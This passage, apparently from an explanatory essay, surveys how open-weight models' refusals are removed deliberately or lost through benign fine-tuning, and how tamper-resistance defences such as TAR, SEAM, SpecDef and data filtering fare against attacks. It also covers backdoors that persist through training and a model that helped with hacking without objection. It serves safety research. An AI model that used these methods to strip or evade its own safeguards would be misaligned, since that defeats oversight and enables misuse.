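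Some open models have few safeguards to remove. British and American government testers evaluated the company's next model, Kimi K3, in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking tasks, which it did without objection. It was the strongest open-weight model on those tests, though well behind the leading American models.

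### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove their refusals and tested how dangerous the result would be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests, which used a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

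The researchers reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its performance on tests such as GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of 20 per cent. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The extra training improved hacking very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

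OpenAI compared these results with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High" capability. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models were about equal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

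OpenAI's case for release therefore depended on the model's limited abilities and the existence of other open models nearly as good, not on the guardrail. This kind of case weakens as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High capability without any one of them looking like a large step. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

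The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could do. Its specialised training sets were fairly small, its software tools were simple, and the researchers did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data. Their comparison with other open models is biased the other way, because they did not train those models to be dangerous too. Still, few developers have published a similar study. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025 and found tampering tests only for gpt-oss. None of the documentation described training to resist tampering, although developers may do such work without reporting it.

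### How many people remove refusals

These laboratory results support the fourth premise of the argument against relying on built-in guardrails, which is that removing them is cheap and leaves the system competent. The fifth premise is that some people will remove the guardrails, and the best evidence for it is the altered models that people publish on Hugging Face.

For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately weakened or removed refusals, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a free program that automates the work and removes most of the need for skill became popular. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, and the number of known producers grew from roughly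 640 to more than 1,055.

Meta's Llama models account for about half of the entries that 10a Labs could trace to a Western base model. Across all origins, 41 per cent of the entries were models small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards. Copying also makes the models difficult to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of them later disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained.

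*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) made an earlier count and found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or under 2 per cent. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The average uncensored model had 15,461 downloads, but only about 8 per cent had more than 10,000, so a small number of popular models must account for most of the downloads.

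The two counts cover different periods and sort models differently, so they cannot be added together. 10a Labs found candidate models by keyword search and had GPT-5 classify them, but did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. Both counts miss models that their makers kept private, which criminals have more reason to do than hobbyists.

Models labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey of 8,608 such models by B. A. Sokhansanj, which found that they complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses, and general chatbots were the largest group. These findings are good evidence for the fifth premise, but they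 do not establish how much harm the altered models have done.

### Losing refusals by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on three popular datasets of ordinary examples. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about pictures. In every case, the share of harmful requests whose responses received the highest harmfulness score rose.

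| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

These losses were much smaller than those from deliberate removal, and the models still refused many harmful requests. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so testing only one kind of request could miss the damage.

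Other teams have found the same effect in later models and with narrower data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral became less safe after training on school mathematics, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), school mathematics substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, though less than harmful data did. The largest loss from harmless data is in models that take speech and other sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on harmless recordings raised compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87 per cent. The researchers had selected those recordings, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user should expect. The trained models could still detect harmful requests but had stopped refusing them.

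Exact percentages deserve some caution. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety tests with incoherent text, which automatic judges score unreliably. Their conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe could change with the choice of test or judge. Many models have now shown an effect in the same direction, but a figure such as 16.1 per cent applies only to the test and judge used to measure it.

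Accidental loss of safety training is a problem for LeCun's plan to have the public fine-tune a common open model, even if everyone has good intentions. A group that trains it on local recipes and folk tales might end up with an assistant that is more willing to help with fraud, and might not notice. Participants in Project Tapestry, who exchange only weights, could not inspect one another's data, and inspecting harmless data would reveal little anyway. They would have to test repeatedly whether the shared model still refused harmful requests as it changed.

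Someone who wants to keep the guardrail can reduce the damage from fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, the share of harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to about 20 per cent, still well above the 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning. Later methods do better. But these methods don't stop people who remove refusals on purpose, since those people have no reason to use them.

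### From language models to planners

People with a language model's weights can remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars or less, and many people do. The model can keep its general abilities afterward. Applying these findings to objective-driven AI is an argument by analogy. V-JEPA 2 came without a guardrail, so its release could not show whether people would remove one.

The part of the argument about access to the files hardly depends on the analogy with language models, because access has nothing to do with the architecture. A planner's abilities also come from its world model, not its guardrail, much as a language model's come from pretraining. The case is stronger for planners in one respect, because LeCun's planning rule already implies that deleting a guardrail does not worsen the best predicted task cost, whereas Lermen and colleagues had to test their altered model to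 find out whether its abilities had survived.

The weakness also appears in audio models. The type of harmless recording that did the most damage to refusals depended on the design of the component that processes sound, so architecture affected how refusals failed but did not prevent the failure. But these are still language models with safety training, and they are much closer to Llama than to a planner with a separate cost module.

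The planner in LeCun's design checks its guardrail at every decision, whereas a language model's refusal depends mostly on the first few words of its response. This helps protect against misleading inputs, but not against edits to the code. If every decision calls the same guardrail function, deleting that function removes the guardrail entirely.

A better objection is that future designs might make competence depend on the guardrail, so that the system could not do its job without it. Sharing weights would not be enough, because refusals and abilities already share weights in Llama 2, and Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals without measurable damage to the abilities. Kim and colleagues' parking planner partly had this dependence, but only because a crash also ruins an attempt to park. LeCun's planning rule, a simple sum of costs, does not create it, though a different architecture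 might.

Some trained behaviours survive further training. *Beyond Safe Data* cites experiments in which safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular cue. This suggests that a guardrail could last longer if nobody knew what triggered it. Such secrecy is difficult to combine with open release, and people can trigger a refusal anyway by asking for something forbidden.

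The demand for altered models may not carry over either. Refusals get in the way of what users want, which is presumably why so many of the altered models end up in chatbots. Few owners would want to remove a guardrail that makes their household robot avoid their children, but they might want to remove one that prevents it from entering a neighbour's house or copying a film. People have most reason to remove the guardrails that protect somebody else, which are the ones that matter most for misuse.

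LeCun's design could prevent accidental loss of guardrails better than safety training does. Fine-tuning a language model can change the same weights that produce its refusals. In a planner, the cost module can be a separate part that stays frozen while a group trains the world model on its own data. Harmless training would then leave the guardrail unchanged. This is a substantial advantage for a platform that the public is supposed to adapt. Testing would still be necessary because, as Byrnes pointed out, a fixed guardrail can stop working when the world model that supplies its input changes.

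## Training a model so that its guardrails resist change

Ordinary safety training is not designed to protect a model's refusals from someone who has the weights and tries to remove them. In the last few years, researchers have developed training methods meant to provide that protection. If one of them worked, a developer could release a model openly and expect most copies to keep the guardrail.

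### What counts as resistance

A guardrail's tamper resistance is the effort needed to break it while keeping the model competent. To measure it, researchers first have to decide what resources an attacker has. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who can change any weight but has limited computing power. It excludes anyone who could use a large fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, because that person could train an unguarded model instead. A guardrail is tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a safety test after a wide range of strong attacks within this limit.

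The definition has to require that the model be competent before tampering. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy it by overwriting the weights with random numbers, which would stop any attack but, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, make the model useless.

A model's competence after tampering also matters, because it determines what the attacker has gained. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (*TamperBench*, 2026) searched for the tampering that produced the most harmful answers, and found that some of it also made the model much less competent. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion weights, fell from 59 to 18 per cent on a general exam. Its answers still scored as harmful on the safety test, so that test alone would have overstated the danger.

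Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine safety and competence in one score. They fine-tune a model on hazardous material for 500 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights, and test it every 100 steps. Safety, S, is the share of questions it gets wrong on a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. Capability, C, is its average share of right answers on three general tests. They multiply the two at each check and add up the results over the whole course of T steps:

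score = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the course and not raw sums. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented model | Safety at four checks | Capability at four checks | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 throughout | 0.24 |
| B, resistant | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6 throughout | 0.36 |
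| C, damaged | 0.75 throughout | 0.25 throughout | 0.19 |

Models A and B start and finish in the same state, so a test given only before and after tampering would rate them equal. Model B resisted tampering much longer, so it scores higher. Model C is the safest at every check, but only because it guesses. If Dahlgren and Muhamed had averaged safety and capability instead of multiplying them, C would tie with A at 0.5. They multiply at each check because totaling safety and capability separately could reward a model that was safe at one time and competent at another.

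Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, scored highest, at 0.358. Three versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences scored 0.321, 0.297 and 0.145, compared with 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Each test had only 100 questions, so the gap between 0.321 and 0.316 means very little. The score also can't distinguish a model that resists relearning biology from one that never learned much of it, and they suspect that Phi-3-Mini scored highest because of its training data.

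### Rehearsing the attack

The defence that came last in that ranking, TAR (short for "tampering attack resistance"), is also the best known. Tamirisa and colleagues train the model against simulated attackers:

1. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles its internal representation of hazardous text.
2. The computer makes a copy of the model and tampers with it by fine-tuning it for 64 steps.
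3. It measures how much hazardous knowledge the tampered copy has regained.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would regain less, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.
5. It repeats this for 750 rounds with different simulated attacks.

The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_tamper(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here, attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L_tamper is high when the tampered copy has regained its hazardous knowledge, and L_keep is high when the untampered model has lost ordinary ability. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two terms.

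The choice of L_tamper matters a lot. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's training error, but the model learned to make the error spike for only the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead trains the model so that the tampered copy's next-token predictions are as uncertain as possible, and in the simulations this uncertainty lasted for the whole attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model answered 70.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models with earlier defences rose back to between 61 and 66 per cent after tampering, but the TAR model averaged only 35.2. It stayed below 30 on similar questions about chemical weapons and hacking. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

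TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests succeeded on the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent on the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's rating for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The average of 35.2 also overstates the protection in biology. Four of the 26 attacks brought the score back to 60 or more, and the most successful one reached 68, almost the undefended level. Attackers can try one method after another and keep the best result, so the highest score measures the protection better than the average does.

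### Making harmful retraining destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method called SEAM that lets the attacker train the model but makes the training ruin it. At each step of training, the computer works out which small change to the weights would reduce the model's error fastest. This direction comes from a list of numbers called the gradient. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful examples, g_h, with the gradient for ordinary ones, g_o:

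L_destroy = cos(g_h, g_o)

The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM pushes it towards −1 so that a training step that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

A short attack might do too little damage, so SEAM adds two more terms:

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · L_destroy

The first term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers from the start, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second rewards refusals and keeps the model stable. The numbers α and β set how much each term counts. Calculating L_destroy's gradient exactly would be far too slow for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change. Training still takes about three times as long as it would without L_destroy.

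SEAM was tested on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. It lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on ordinary tests only from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, and the model could still learn harmless new tasks about as well as before. The model stayed mostly safe after mild harmful retraining. The strongest attack reduced its average score on the ordinary tests to below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of them.

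SEAM exposes a problem with TamperTest's score. An invented model D, added to the example above, starts like A but collapses to C's level as soon as anyone tampers with it. It scores 0.25, almost the same as the ordinary model A, although the attacker ends up with nothing useful. A model that becomes useless after tampering is a success for a guardrail against misuse, but a single score cannot distinguish it from a model that was already useless when the developer released it.

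Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 per cent while its score for ordinary ability stays above 30. By that standard, SEAM withstood every attack in their main test. In another test, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the remaining categories. The mildest attack left harmfulness at 11.7 per cent and ordinary ability at 49.7, so the model narrowly counted as compromised, though the undefended model reached 27.1 per cent harmfulness. They acknowledge gaps in their evidence on very large models and on attacks designed to teach one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. The second gap is more serious, because a capable attacker who learned how SEAM works would try that kind of attack.

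### Slowing down all further training

A third kind of defence reshapes the weights so that further training has little effect. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents the best version of this defence and proves its limits.

Training resembles walking downhill in fog, with the height of the ground standing for the model's error. Where the slope changes sharply, long steps overshoot, so the walker has to take short ones. In the simplest case, with a smooth bowl-shaped valley, the guarantee for the fastest standard method requires k steps, where

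k ≥ √( 2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε ) − 1

L measures how sharply the slope can change, ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is the error the trainer will accept. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100. In a real model the effect can be more drastic, because the steps have to be so small that the computer's rounding cancels them.

The team's method, SpecDef, raises L without changing the model's answers. If a tiny model computes a × b × x, with a and b both equal to 1, adding 0.01 to b changes the output by 1 per cent. If a is 1,000 and b is 0.001, the output is the same, but adding 0.01 to b multiplies it by 11. SpecDef makes a similar change to a few layers of a neural network. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers that determine how strongly a layer stretches its input, then inserts another layer that shrinks the result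 by the same factor.

The treatment takes under 15 seconds for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it changed scores on ordinary tests by about a point at most. Once the enlargement was big enough, attempts to retrain either model broke it, even with training algorithms designed for sharply changing slopes.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so a school could not adapt the model to its own language. LeCun wants the public to fine-tune an open platform, which this protection would prevent. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can block only some kinds of training.

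An attacker who understands the method can provably undo it by making the model larger. If M is the greatest stretch in any layer, making the model k times as large can reduce it to the kth root of M. For example, tripling the size reduces a stretch of 1,000,000 to 100. The defender can choose an enormous M, but the size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. In a test on a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times as large to undo a factor of 100,000, and about 10 times as large to undo a factor of 10 million. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

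Under fairly standard assumptions, the proof covers every defence that works only by making harmful training slow. It does not obviously cover SEAM, which depends on the direction of training as well as its speed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that methods like theirs are useful against accidents and attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a state. They point to architectural changes, cryptography and secure hardware for stronger guarantees.

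### What outside testers found

Developers have tended to overestimate their own defences. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which makes a model's internal representation of harmful questions resemble random noise.

Researchers ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, varying only the randomness in training. The published results fell within the range they found, but the most successful run of each attack brought the model's biology knowledge score back above 60 per cent, close to its level before TAR. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples. In some of the repeated runs, that model became almost as harmful as the undefended one.

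Qi and colleagues also recovered much of the biology knowledge by training the TAR model on material that contained none of it. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights, and TAR had only made it hard to reach. Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the first tests had missed. For example, a newer version of the TAR model became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

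They recommend that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the published version claims hundreds. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences last several hundred steps when other people test them.

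TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues first published in February 2026, is the broadest outside test so far. It covers 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences, and nine kinds of tampering, two of which use harmless data to imitate accidents. For each model and kind of tampering, TamperBench automatically tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, by no more than 10 per cent. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused.

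Every model had a worst case above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst case for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, the largest improvement among the defended versions. But before any tampering, the TAR version scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

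Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Most made almost no difference. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, and the models still became harmful after tampering. In a smaller trial without added defences, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after tampering, so size alone did not protect them.

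TamperBench tests refusals. TAR has also done badly at protecting hazardous knowledge, where its developers' claims were much stronger. Rosati and colleagues compared it with nine other defences, and ordinary fine-tuning brought biology knowledge back above 60 per cent with all ten, usually within about 130 steps for TAR. TamperBench did not include SEAM or SpecDef, so the evidence for those two still comes mainly from their developers.

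The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2 per cent of the data harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this weaker attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but on Llama 3 8B it fell only to 0.41. This kind of protection might help a community that fine-tunes an open model on a large collection of text, some of it harmful, but someone trying to remove the guardrail would use more harmful data.

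Defences built against retraining, including a self-destructive one, have also failed against cheaper changes that involve no retraining, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports.

### Could competence depend on the guardrail?

Someone could delete LeCun's guardrail objective from the planner's sum without any training. The deletion would therefore not trigger SEAM's damage, and SpecDef's obstacles to training would not matter. Tamper-resistant training might stop people from teaching a planner's world model new things, but it would not protect the cost module.

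A new architecture's guardrail could be harder to remove if the planner needed it to work. Designers could attempt this by having the two share a component. For example, the network that predicts whether anyone will get hurt could also supply the world model with people's locations. Without that network, the coffee robot would bump into people and spill the coffee. But an attacker could leave the network running and remove its injury predictions from the planner's objective. The robot would still work, so sharing a network does not make its competence depend on following the guardrail.

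Another possibility is to train the world model only on situations that guarded plans lead to. A planner without the guardrail would then often choose plans whose results it could not predict. V-JEPA 2 already has a limit of this kind on how far it can move the robot arm at once. An attacker could still gather the missing data and train the world model on it, so the protection would depend on how hard that is. A more serious problem is that the guardrail relies on an accurate world model, so leaving out this data would also make the guarded system less safe.

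SEAM is the nearest thing so far to a model whose competence depends on its guardrail. It creates the dependence by training an ordinary architecture, and only for one kind of change. A design that built in the dependence might hold up better, but its developer would have to show this by experiment. A convincing test would give outside teams the complete planner, an explanation of how it works and a budget. They could edit the code as well as retrain the model, and would try to produce a planner that ignores the guardrail and still does its job. The developer would then report their cheapest success as a ratio:

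r = (cost of the cheapest successful removal) / (cost of training an equally competent unguarded planner)

For ordinary safety training, r is close to 0. If it were close to 1, an attacker would gain almost nothing by starting from the released planner, but current methods for language models leave r far below 1. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

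The test would also need a planner of the same size trained without the guardrail, to show how much the guardrail reduces ordinary performance, and honest users trying to adapt the guarded planner to new tasks. TAR does poorly on the first check, and SpecDef would fail the second. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets a goal for language models that comes closer to meeting both. The released model should keep its normal usefulness, but later training on fresh data should fail to teach it one designated ability.

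Even guardrails that are hard to remove would protect people only until someone removed them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, which limits the number of people who can tamper with them. But it also points out that anyone who succeeds can share the altered model, which others then need only download.

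## Guardrails made by leaving out knowledge or goals

Safety training, TAR and SEAM all try to restrain a model that already has a dangerous ability. A developer can instead leave the ability out. An attacker then has to add what was left out, so the guardrail's strength depends on how hard that is. Researchers have tried keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data, and have proposed designing systems that have no goals of their own.

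### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data

Several developers, including OpenAI, filter hazardous documents out of their pretraining data, but they publish few details. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text, while the others got a version without most of the documents on biology relevant to weapons.

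The full filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of specialised terms, which a language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent pass and go straight into the training data. A small neural network then estimates whether each remaining document covers the hazardous topics or only shares their vocabulary, as much ordinary medical writing does. The network added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. For the most heavily filtered model, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

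The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that models could answer without reading them, and added a version of the test in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not fall.

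The team then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. Similar harmless training had restored it in the TAR model, so this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

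O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the bottleneck. The biology documents and test questions in their study came from a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. That collection is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which would take more expertise to assemble. But only the first person has to pay for the data, since others can copy the documents or the retrained model.

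The team tried to strengthen the guardrail by adding false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. The attempt failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the intended answers to the test questions.

The test models were also small, handled only text and were less capable than other open models of their size. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology and chemistry it retains, and this experiment cannot show how often.

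### Supplying the knowledge from outside

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer before each. The filtered models did well because they had learned to read scientific prose, even though they had not learned this part of science.

One defense of leaving out knowledge is that a person who can find the right passage, or connect the model to a search engine that can, may not need the model at all. This is a fair argument when the danger lies in a single fact. It is weaker when the hard part is reading a hundred papers, noticing which ones conflict and turning them into a plan, since a capable model could do much of that work with documents that were not in its training data.

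Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, made the filtered models worse at using passages supplied to them. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Filtering does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering, although it appears to have a firmer basis than defences added after training. Those defences hide or suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it for the first time. Several of the researchers behind SpecDef showed the limits of filtering in October 2026. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero between the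 weights and the choice of removed documents after perfect filtering, and zero between the output and the right answers when a model has completely lost an ability. The researchers proved that both measurements can be zero in a model that regains the ability in a single training step.

The proof needs only one weight. Suppose that the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model computes

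output = a · x

The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0, whatever the right answer is. The training error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time.

A second example has two weights and computes a · b · x. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, it also recovers in one step. If both weights are 0, it never recovers by this kind of training, because changing either weight slightly while the other is 0 leaves the output at 0 and so doesn't reduce the error. The two versions give identical answers and contain identical information, but only the second resists this training.

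The one-weight model relearns quickly because its input already contains the answer, and training only has to make the model use it. A filtered language model has a weaker form of this advantage because it keeps the general science and reading ability that make the missing subject easier to learn.

Rosati and colleagues also retested the Deep Ignorance models. It is possible to rewrite a network's weights so that it gives the same answers but learns at a different speed, which is the property that SpecDef uses for defence. They ran short training sessions on the biology questions, three for each version of a model:

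| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

A rewriting that took little effort therefore removed the filtered model's advantage on the questions used in training. The gap also shrank from about 15 points to 6, which is close to the variation between runs, on the other questions, which measure knowledge better because a model cannot memorise their answers. Based on the last row, a developer who had filtered nothing could have claimed more resistance than the filtered model had.

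Rosati and colleagues first call the original resistance "simply artifacts" of the way the weights were written. Their test does not support so strong a claim, since it used 293 training steps on test questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps on scientific text. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attacker and deny only that missing information proves it will. A developer who filters the data still has to measure tamper resistance by attacking the model, including with attacks that rewrite the weights first.

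### From facts to tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering would work as well for behaviour as it does for facts. Other teams had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, but their models were sometimes easier to mislead than unfiltered ones and did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can catch. A tendency, such as trying to comply with any request, requires no precise knowledge and could come from almost anywhere in the data.

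Goals are closer to tendencies than to facts. A developer cannot delete every document that mentions wanting something from the training data, because such documents include most novels, letters and news reports. To make a model without goals, the developer has to change how it learns from them.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's research at LawZero is an attempt to make AI safer by leaving out goals. He thinks that language models acquire goals nobody chose for them, partly by imitating people, who want to survive and get their way, and partly from training that rewards them for results. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They want people to use it to do research, check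 the actions of other AI systems, and design more advanced AI safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact account of the central component, the Predictor. Two features of its training are supposed to keep goals out:

- **Labelled claims:** The training data separate "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". The Predictor learns to explain why people write what they do, which may involve their goals, without learning to write as they would.
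- **No reward for consequences:** Training compares the Predictor's answers with a fixed set of data. It never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of what happened after people used its answers.

A weather model, by comparison, can forecast a storm without having any preference about whether it arrives, and nobody trains the model by rewarding it for what the weather turns out to be.

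Bengio and colleagues then set a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks were grouped by their training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

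Bengio and colleagues base their argument that R is tiny on how much coordination a large harm requires. In one example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental health chatbot. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction, before the chatbot could seriously harm them all. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and they are right to be cautious, because a single false belief about what harms people could cause thousands of mistakes at once. Nobody can yet calculate R or C for a real system.

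Even a proof that both numbers are small would not address open release, because the result covers only harm that originates in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse of an honest Predictor and the safety of agents built on top of one.

### Hawkins and intelligence without inherited drives

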